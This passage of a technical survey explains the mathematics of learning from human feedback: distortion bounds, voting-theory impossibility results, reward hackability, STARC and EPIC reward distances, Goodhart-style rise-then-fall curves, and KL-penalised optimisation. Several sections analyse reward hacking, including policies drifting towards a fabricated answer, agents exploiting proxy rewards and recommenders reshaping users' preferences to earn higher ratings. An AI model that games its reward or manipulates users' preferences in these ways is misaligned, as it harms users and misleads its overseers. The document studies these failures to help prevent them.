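*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can be when comparisons cannot always identify the best answer. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility that the trained policy achieves. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. A larger β means more consistent choices.

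When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 1 this is 1.08, so the loss can be small. For β = 5 it is 2.53, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a case in which one answer has a higher average utility than the others, but comparisons don't reveal it. Suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses the special answer 99.3% of the time, and the large group chooses against it 51.2% of the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison comes out at fifty-fifty and no method can tell which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.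 The loss arises because a preference a hundred times as strong moves the choice probability only about forty times as far from one half.

One method attains the bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score altogether. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, which may mean mixing several answers. Gölz and colleagues' proof starts from an inequality. If a person values one answer at u and another at v, both between 0 and 1, then

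P(picks the first) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let π_N be the Nash policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π_N wins at least half its comparisons against π*, averaging the inequality over people and answers gives 0 ≤ β(U(π_N)/4 − ℓU(π*)). Therefore U(π*)/U(π_N) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

Standard training on a learned reward does worse, especially when it has to stay near the base policy. For large β the worst cases are roughly these:

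| Method | Any policy permitted | Policy must stay near the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Between β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |

The exponential loss arises only when the comparison data differ from the base policy in a particular way. Suppose answer c dominates the comparison data but the base policy almost never gives it. The reward is then fitted mainly to how other answers fare against c and can get the order of a and b wrong, while the limit on KL divergence leaves the policy to choose mostly between a and b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the comparison data come from the base policy itself. If the two members of each pair are not drawn independently, the loss can be unbounded.

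A distortion bound guarantees limited regret, expressed as a ratio, so a policy can satisfy it and still be worse than the base policy. It also assumes that everyone's utilities share the range from 0 to 1, which limits how much anyone's strongest need can count.

If half the users want one answer and half another, any single policy disappoints someone, but a system that can tell the users apart can serve both. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal bound to many overlapping groups at once, provided that the system has data on who belongs to which group. On human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed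 to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Asking each person a second question can also help. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, their answers split fifty-fifty, just as they do when half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. If each person answers twice, independently, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences rarely do. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under assumptions about how preferences depend on known features of the answers.

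### Impossibility theorems from voting theory

Other authors go further and argue that feedback from many people cannot be combined acceptably at all. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Consider a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that the rule must make one person a dictator if it meets three conditions:

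- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options does not depend on how people rank a third.
- The group's ranking is transitive, so that if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.

Reward learning in the idealised setting above has no dictator, but it breaks the second condition, since removing green in the colour example reverses the order of red and blue. The theorem therefore does not rule out reward learning, but it does mean that any method must give up at least one of the conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a huge literature has explored the effects of weakening each one. Arrow's setting also contains only rankings, not noisy choices.

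Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen. It shows that if at least two people each have the final say on some private matter, no rule can respect both those rights and unanimous preferences in every possible case. Sen's example was a prude, a libertine and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine do so. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread. If each decides about their own reading, the libertine reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude did. Mishra concludes that a model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem supports much less than this, because it guarantees a conflict only for some combinations of preferences. Mishra's own example, which uses three political statements, produces no conflict.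 The statement left after the two people exercise their rights is one person's favourite, so no alternative is better for both.

A third obstacle is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, barring ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle. They also proved that, for any fixed number of judges, three or more, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof of this second result assumes judges draw their rankings independently from a model in which no answer is more than a fixed factor more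 attractive than another.

The result depends heavily on that assumption, which packs ever more answers into a fixed range of appeal. It would not hold for people judging a correct proof against a thousand wrong ones. A cycle among poor answers may also be harmless, and Liu and colleagues give an example in which one answer beats every member of a cycle. When there is no such winner, Nash learning mixes answers. In the three-way split, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

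A reward with a separate score for every answer always satisfies unanimity. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the answers, and they can violate even unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved this for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

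A simplified example with one judge shows how a learned reward can overrule everyone. Describe three answers by two features: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). A judge who values the first feature at half the second ranks them a, c, b. If the model's weights have limited total size, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that feature separates a from both other answers. The model then ranks b above c, which contradicts the judge. With several judges, disagreement limits the weights in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that rewards that are weighted sums of features do respect unanimity under idealised data whose comparisons cover all directions evenly, so the choice of comparisons may matter as much as the form of the model. Their negative results are worst cases and give no estimate of how often large reward models overrule everyone.

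### Tasks that no reward expresses

These results assume that each person's intent can be written as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, or a partial ranking of sequences of events. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gave algorithms that construct a reward when one exists and detect when none does.

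*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as a simple example of a task that no Markov reward can express. If a reward makes always going north and always going south both optimal, then north and south are both optimal moves at every point, so an agent that switches between them is also optimal. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

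Defenders of reward can answer both examples. A reward can favour repeating the agent's first move if the state includes that move, and a language model's state normally contains the whole conversation. In the game, the KL penalty makes the even mixture the exact solution when the rewards are equal and the base policy plays each move equally often. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the task specifies what an agent must do in a state it never reaches. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in that state, because they produce identical outcomes, but someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to separate them.

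### Values behind preferences, and preferences that change

A more basic objection is that preferences represent values poorly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference records the conclusion of someone's moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

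The formula from Rafailov and colleagues offers a partial reply. For single answers, any policy that stays within the base policy's range is optimal for some reward, including a policy that follows negotiated standards perfectly. A reward can therefore produce the right behaviour even if nobody's values are numbers. But it doesn't record the reasons behind the standards, which matter in new cases. Suppose that judges mark down an assistant for writing a student's essay. They may object to cheating or to long answers, and their scores would be the same either way. The difference would matter when an office worker asks for a long report, because only the objection to long answers would count against writing it.

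Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that there is no correct rate at which to trade liberty against safety. A developer can score the two separately, but a system that has to act must still trade one off against the other. This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and it applies equally to a human official who has to decide the same case.

The hardest case for a fixed U is a system that changes what people want. Suppose a reader values calm news at 3 and angry news at 1, but a month of angry news would change these values to 1 and 5. The system should supply calm news according to the reader's present values. But a system that optimises later ratings gains by changing the reader, who would then rate angry news at 5, whereas a reader given calm news would rate it at only 3. Always using the original values would avoid this, but it would also count against a teacher who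 gives someone a taste for poetry. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self could rule out almost everything.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised the problem of aligning an AI with people whose preferences change and can be influenced by the AI. They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be useful.

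Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tasks under outside supervision, and objects only to specifications that stop updating while the system changes the world around them. But continual updating does not solve the problem if the new feedback comes from people whose tastes the system has already shaped, because each update then rewards the system for having shaped them.

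## Theorems on when a higher learned score means a better outcome

Suppose now that a single fixed reward, U, does express what people want. A learned reward, r̂, will still differ from U somewhere, and developers will optimise r̂ anyway. The theorems in this section concern how much the two can differ before a policy with a higher learned score can be worse. They hold for any fixed true reward. Because U represents human intent here, the difference includes both estimation error and judgement error. For a policy π, r̂(π) and U(π) are the average totals of learned and true reward that π collects.

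### Proxies that can never mislead

The strictest link would be that raising r̂ can never lower U. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

r̂(π′) > r̂(π) and U(π′) < U(π).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties do no harm, so r̂ may rise while U stays the same.

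Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, written [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen but is safe. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning more of the attic and bedroom, which gains the owner at least 1, and skipping the kitchen loses the owner at most 1. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which counts only the attic, is not safe. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its score rises from 0 to 1 but the value to the owner drops from 2 to 1.

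Whether a proxy can safely ignore small differences in value also depends on the true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a higher score under the proxy [1, 1, 1] never means a worse outcome. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it can, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

The safe cases depend on the robot either always or never cleaning each room. If it can also choose at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the score but lowers the value.

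Skalse and colleagues proved that when all randomised policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

This is because expected reward is linear in a policy's visit counts. Let F(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)·F(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and the policies with the same true value lie on a flat surface through that point. The proxy has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, the proxy is higher and the true reward lower in a wedge between them. When the available policies fill the space around the point, some of them lie in this wedge, which makes the rewards hackable.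 Avoiding this requires the surfaces to coincide. The two rewards then rise either in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite directions, which also makes them hackable.

For single answers to a prompt, this means that r̂ must equal a·U + b for some positive a, unless r̂ or U is constant. A fitted network will almost never satisfy this exactly. Considering only near-optimal or near-deterministic policies does not relax this condition, because the sets of such policies still have volume in the space of policies.

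When the set of policies is finite, however, a reward can be unhackable with respect to U without ranking the policies in quite the same way. If U is gradually changed into its opposite, there is a first moment when two policies tie, before any pair has swapped places, and the reward at that moment is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment and the reward becomes trivial.

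A simplification is an unhackable proxy that may give two policies the same score when their true values differ, but must keep every tie in the true reward. If the robot cannot choose at random, [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2], but [1, 1, 0] does not simplify [1, 1, 1], because it scores the attic and the kitchen differently when the true reward values them equally. Some rewards have only a trivial simplification, even when the robot cannot choose at random.

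Language models fit neither case neatly. Training changes their probabilities continuously, so their policies do not form a finite set. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the policies it can represent have no volume in the full policy space. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that permits a safe proxy and one that does not. The first example offers little reassurance, because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just two policies in the set in opposite orders.

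A better reason for calm is that the definition of hackability is, in the words of Skalse and colleagues, "arguably too strict". For example, a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty has a low score on a dishwashing proxy and a high true value. Its existence makes the proxy hackable, but a robot is unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. Hackability also does not guarantee that hacking will happen, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Under a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict, hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the policy worse than the one it started from.

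Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating the trained policy before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem alone gives little indication of how urgent it is, because a reward counts as hackable if the true reward can fall at all while the learned score rises, whether the drop is a millionth of a point or disastrous.

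### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

If r̂(π) and U(π) differ by at most B for every policy, then a policy with a higher score can be worse by at most 2B, since each of the two policies compared contributes an error of at most B. Such a reversal matters little when B is small. But B bounds the error over a whole course of behaviour, so it can be large even when the error at each step is small.

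*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an extreme case. An agent can reach a goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. The best policy on the proxy stays at the stepping stone and never goes to the goal.

Errors in a simulator build up similarly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a simulator with the wrong transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two policies under much the same conditions as a wrong reward. It also limits the size of the reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real probabilities of an action's results. Over an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, each policy's expected total discounted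 reward in the simulator is within δh² of its real value. With δ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 out of a possible 10 points for a horizon of 10, but can be up to 10 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100.

The ordinary numerical distance between two rewards also does not show whether they rank policies the same way. Scaling and potential shaping can change a reward's values by a large amount without changing how it ranks policies. The rewards (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) for two answers differ by only 0.01 on each answer but rank the answers in opposite orders.

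Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore standardise both rewards before comparing them. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove the differences due to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each reward by its size, so that scale drops out.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy and replace the reward for each action with that action's advantage. The advantage is how much better it is to take the action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. Developers can estimate it by sampling, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

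For single answers, the first step can simply subtract the average. Consider three answers:

| Answer | U | r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough | 3 | 2 |
| Showy | 2 | 3 |

Subtracting the average of 5/3 from each column and dividing the result by its length gives about (−0.77, 0.62, 0.15) for U and (−0.77, 0.15, 0.62) for r̂. The angle between the two vectors is about 38 degrees. Half the distance between them, the 0-to-1 measure that Skalse and Abate used in their work on misspecification, is 0.33.

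The main theorem turns such a distance into a limit on harm. If r̂(π2) is at least r̂(π1), then

U(π1) − U(π2) ≤ C · (max U − min U) · d(U, r̂),

where d is the STARC distance, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and C is a constant. In the example, always giving the thorough answer scores 2 on r̂. Giving the showy answer two thirds of the time and the useless one otherwise also scores 2, but U drops from 3 to 1.33, which is 56% of its range. C must therefore be at least 1.7 here.

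If π1 is the base policy and π2 is the trained one, the theorem bounds how much training can lower U, but it does not guarantee an improvement. If π2 is the best policy on r̂, the same inequality also bounds its regret relative to the best policy on U.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that the loss for some pair of policies is always at least a fixed multiple of the range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance that is harmless in one environment may be serious in another.

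*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier measure, EPIC. It removes potential shaping from two rewards by averaging over a chosen distribution of states and actions, including transitions that may be impossible in the training environment. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). If the chosen distribution covers the transitions that matter, a small distance limits the regret from following the optimal policy for one reward when the other is the true one, even in untested environments.

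Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards rather than with the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. If that difference is 1, losing 0.9 is nearly the worst possible result, but the bound may be far above 1 because of large rewards that don't affect how policies are ranked. The EPIC distance can also be positive between reward functions that rank all policies identically.

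But STARC is precise because it compares rewards in only one environment. In the earlier button example, the damaging reward has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward in the simulator. Its EPIC distance cannot be zero, because then the two rewards would have the same optimal policies in both environments. If developers know where a system will operate, they can calculate STARC for that environment. Otherwise, they have more reason to use EPIC or a later variant, such as the one in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which is designed for environments where few transitions are possible and has a similar bound for optimal policies.

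In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Distances were harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance was 0 and the maximum possible was 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, but a regret bound based on such an inaccurate estimate would be almost useless.

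Measuring the distance from r̂ to U requires knowing U. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and placing more trust in larger clusters of similar models. This may expose estimation errors, but models trained on data from the same judges can agree closely because they have all learned the same mistakes.

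### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A distance bound limits the damage by the end of training but does not determine when the damage begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry of visit counts to explain why the true reward often rises and then falls during training on a proxy. The achievable policies form a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space. Training on the proxy roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which goes straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face and then slides along the face.

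With the three answers above, the shape is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Training starts in the middle, where each answer has probability 1/3 and both r̂ and U average 1.67. It first moves probability away from the useless answer, until the policy gives the thorough answer 40% of the time and the showy one 60%. At that point r̂ averages 2.6 and U averages 2.4. The useless answer now has zero probability, so the path turns and follows the edge towards the showy answer. Along this edge, r̂ rises to 3 while U falls to 2.

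The learned reward's accuracy stayed the same throughout. While the path could follow the proxy's direction, the 38-degree angle between the two rewards guaranteed that both increased. At the edge, the path had to turn, and moving in the new direction reduced U. The exact solution with a KL penalty follows a curve instead of turning sharply, but U still rises and then falls. With equal starting probabilities, U peaks at about 2.19 when λ is near 1, then falls to 2 as λ shrinks.

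The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the angle between r̂ and U is at most θ, and that training is moving at an angle φ to r̂. In the worst case, U lies on the far side of r̂, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. U is certain not to fall as long as this is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ ≥ sin θ.

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement, as a fraction of the steepest gain possible. Karwowski and colleagues stop training when this fraction drops below sin θ. In the example, the fraction is 100% on the first leg and 33% on the second. Since sin 38° is about 62%, training stops at the turn, with U at its peak of 2.4.

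The rule provably prevents any fall in U if θ is a valid bound. If the proxy's gain per unit of movement only declines during training, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst-case outcome. However, it can stop too early, because the true reward may not be the worst case. If the three answers were really worth 0, 2 and 2.5, the angle would be well within the bound, but the rule would still stop at 2.3, although continuing would have reached 2.5.

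Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls, using grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, with proxies ranging from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

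We can infer little about language models from either figure, because both come from small artificial environments with randomly generated errors, whereas human judges make systematic errors. The 19.3% also depends on how the experimenters chose the proxies. The experimenters could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards, but a developer would have to estimate it, perhaps from the amount of training data or from expert judgement. If the experts share the original judges' blind spots, they will underestimate the angle, and training could then do as much harm as it would without the rule. A very cautious estimate can end training too soon, because as θ approaches 90 degrees, sin θ approaches 1 and the rule stops training at the first turn. The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

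### Proxies that leave something out

The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen, at least when it did not choose what to clean by flipping a coin, because cleaning the attic took nothing away from the kitchen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the things people care about compete for limited resources.

In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and people always want more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. The proxy increases with some attributes and leaves out at least one, and a robot optimises it without limit. One of their examples is a recommendation system where four attributes matter equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and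 engagement.

Suppose that the two attributes in the proxy start at 1 each and the other two, diversity and well-being, start at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. Moving resources to the first pair initially raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. The proxy is then 10, and it can rise to 14.1 if diversity and well-being drop to zero. Utility would then also be 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

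The loss in this example is limited, because pushing an attribute below zero frees no further resources. The general theorem covers cases without that limit. It assumes that utility increases continuously with every attribute, and that lowering any attribute always frees some resources for the others. It also assumes that, for any given level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility lie within a bounded region, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, completely optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

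In a simple case, two attributes x and y share a fixed budget, x + y ≤ 0, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The proxy contains only x. Starting from zero, shifting one unit from y to x lowers utility by 1.1, two units by 5.5 and three by 18. Each further unit of x adds less utility and each lost unit of y removes more, so utility falls without limit unless y has a lower bound.

The theorem doesn't depend on the algorithm or on which attributes the designers choose, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the boundedness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But several of its assumptions are strong. Many omitted attributes can't fall below a level people could tolerate, and some improve along with the proxy instead of competing with it. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit, whereas developers of language models usually restrict how far training can go.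 The result applies most clearly to cases like the evaluator who never notices security holes. If security takes effort that could go into features the evaluator does notice, strong optimisation will sacrifice security for those features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a proxy that matches utility for the remaining attributes is safe, because any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Updating can help if the robot never wastes resources, utility has diminishing returns and the constraint is convex. People can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter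 most per unit of resources. Utility is certain to rise as long as the state stays close to where it was when they chose the proxy, so they must replace the proxy before the state moves too far.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that matter most and least, and the robot trades one against the other without changing anything else. For this to work, people must know how much every attribute currently matters, including those they left out of the proxy, and the robot must be able to avoid affecting anything outside its reward.

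## Theorems on optimisation that stays close to the base policy

A language model trained with a KL penalty stays near π0, unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Developers also usually fit the learned reward to comparisons of answers that π0 or a similar model wrote. The learned reward can therefore be right about the answers the policy is likely to give, even if it is badly wrong about most possible answers.

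The main positive results start from how well r̂ matches a true reward U on the base policy's own answers, and show how much of that match remains after a limited amount of optimisation. The theorems hold for any U, so whether a result concerns human intent or only human judgement depends on how developers measure the match.

### An exact formula for the change in true reward

Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of answer y. For the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem,

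w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/λ) / E_π0[exp(r̂/λ)].

Under the base policy, w averages 1, because the new probabilities add up to one. The trained policy's average of U is the base policy's average of w·U. Subtracting the base policy's average of U gives

ΔU = E_π0[w·U] − E_π0[w]·E_π0[U] = Cov_π0(U, w).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and uses it to predict the result of training from the base policy's answers alone. The true reward rises exactly when training tends to favour answers that are better than the base policy's average. Whether it rises depends on the covariance of U with the exponential of r̂/λ, rather than with r̂ itself. When λ is small, the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores.

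Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one vague, one correct and one fabricated, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 3, so it is accurate for the first two and 4 points too high for the fabricated one. The base policy fabricates only 1% of the time.

| Penalty weight λ | Vague | Correct | Fabricated | Mean r̂ | Mean U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
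| 1.5 | 42% | 53% | 5% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 |

At λ = 1, the factors w are 0.54, 1.46 and 10.8. The average of w·U under the base policy is 0.39 × 1.46 − 0.01 × 10.8 = 0.46, a gain of 0.08 over the starting value of 0.38. The true reward peaks at λ ≈ 1.3 and falls below its starting value when λ is below about 0.78.

For weak optimisation the formula becomes simpler. When λ is large, w is close to 1 + (r̂ − E_π0[r̂])/λ, so

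ΔU ≈ Cov_π0(U, r̂)/λ.

In the example, the covariance of U and r̂ is 0.20, so the predicted gain at λ = 10 is 0.020, almost exactly the true gain. If the learned reward correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's answers and has no extreme values, a small enough amount of optimisation is certain to help. This is a formal link between the two rewards, and its condition is much easier to meet than ranking all policies correctly. But it doesn't specify how small the amount of optimisation must be.

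Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the exact solution raises the learned reward by exactly λ times the sum of KL(π ‖ π0) and KL(π0 ‖ π). No method can gain more with the same KL(π ‖ π0), and real training gains less. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the exact solution would have gained up to 2.76 points over the range of divergences they examined. The best runs of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, gained about 2.1, and direct preference optimisation gained 1.7. Sampling up to 10,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gained 2.72, but few developers have enough computing power to do that for every prompt.

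The exponential formula for w therefore describes an ideal that current algorithms fall well short of. The identity ΔU = Cov_π0(U, w) still holds if w is the trained policy's actual w, because the derivation works for any policy that gives only answers the base policy can give.

### How a weaker penalty amplifies errors

Write ε = r̂ − U for the whole error in the learned reward. The exact solution is proportional to

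π0(y) · exp(U(y)/λ) · exp(ε(y)/λ).

The first two factors give the policy that developers would have got from training on the true reward. The error multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ε/λ), before rescaling. For the fabricated answer, this factor is 55 at λ = 1 and 2,981 at λ = 0.5. Training on U would have reached an average U of 0.63 at λ = 1 and 0.83 at λ = 0.5, so halving λ increases the loss due to the error from 0.17 to 0.98.

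Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for this loss and describe it as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. The factor exp(ε/λ) does grow this way, but the loss itself levels off because it can't exceed the difference between the best answer and the worst. The damage comes from overrating bad answers relative to good ones, so a large error can be harmless. If r̂ = 2U, for example, the error is as large as U, but training on r̂ gives a higher true reward than training on U with the same λ, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

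They also prove a bound that requires only the typical size of the error. For any two bounded rewards r and s, the policies trained on them differ in average U by at most

C_λ · σ_U · (root-mean-square of r − s under π0),

where σ_U is the standard deviation of U under the base policy. The constant C_λ is at most exp(2B/λ)/λ, with B the largest absolute value that either reward takes. If r̂ is close enough to U on the base policy's answers, training on it is nearly as good as training on U. The constant is hopeless for practical purposes, though. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.4 and the bound at λ = 1 comes to about 82, when the actual loss is 0.17 and no loss could exceed 2.

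The same bound leads to a theorem on averaging reward models. Suppose developers train n reward models independently and optimise the policy against their average. As n grows, the policy's true reward converges to what it would be if the policy were optimised against the mean of all reward models that such training could produce. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If that mean equals the true reward U, optimising the average becomes as good as optimising U as n grows.

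If half the runs scored the fabricated answer 3 and the other half scored it −5, the average would approach the correct value of −1. But if every run scores it 3, because the judges believed the fabrication or because all the models started from the same network, the average is still 3, even with a thousand models. Averaging removes only the estimation error that varies from run to run, not shared estimation error or judgement error. This is consistent with experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

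One kind of shared error arises from how developers choose which answers to compare. Suppose judges compare answers within two groups, those written with a search tool and those written from memory, but never across them. Adding 5 points to every answer in the first group changes none of the predicted choices, so even unlimited data of this kind cannot rule out such a shift. At λ = 1, the shift would multiply the odds of using the tool by 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that feedback should record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. That might help, but the main problem here seems to be the missing comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing some answers across the two groups would determine the offset.

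### What a correlation can guarantee

Nobody knows ε for every answer, so a practical guarantee has to start from a summary of how well r̂ matches U. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation ρ between the two rewards under the base policy, and calls r̂ a correlated proxy if ρ is positive. This completes the paper's definition of reward hacking, given earlier, as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up worse than the base policy.

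One part of the definition excludes proxies such as −U, which would also lower the true reward if optimised but which nobody would have chosen. Under the other part, a mediocre policy does not count as reward hacking if the base policy was worse. The definition also allows r̂ to be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the base policy never shows, which makes it far easier to satisfy than unhackability.

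One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars are optimised for speed, they learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

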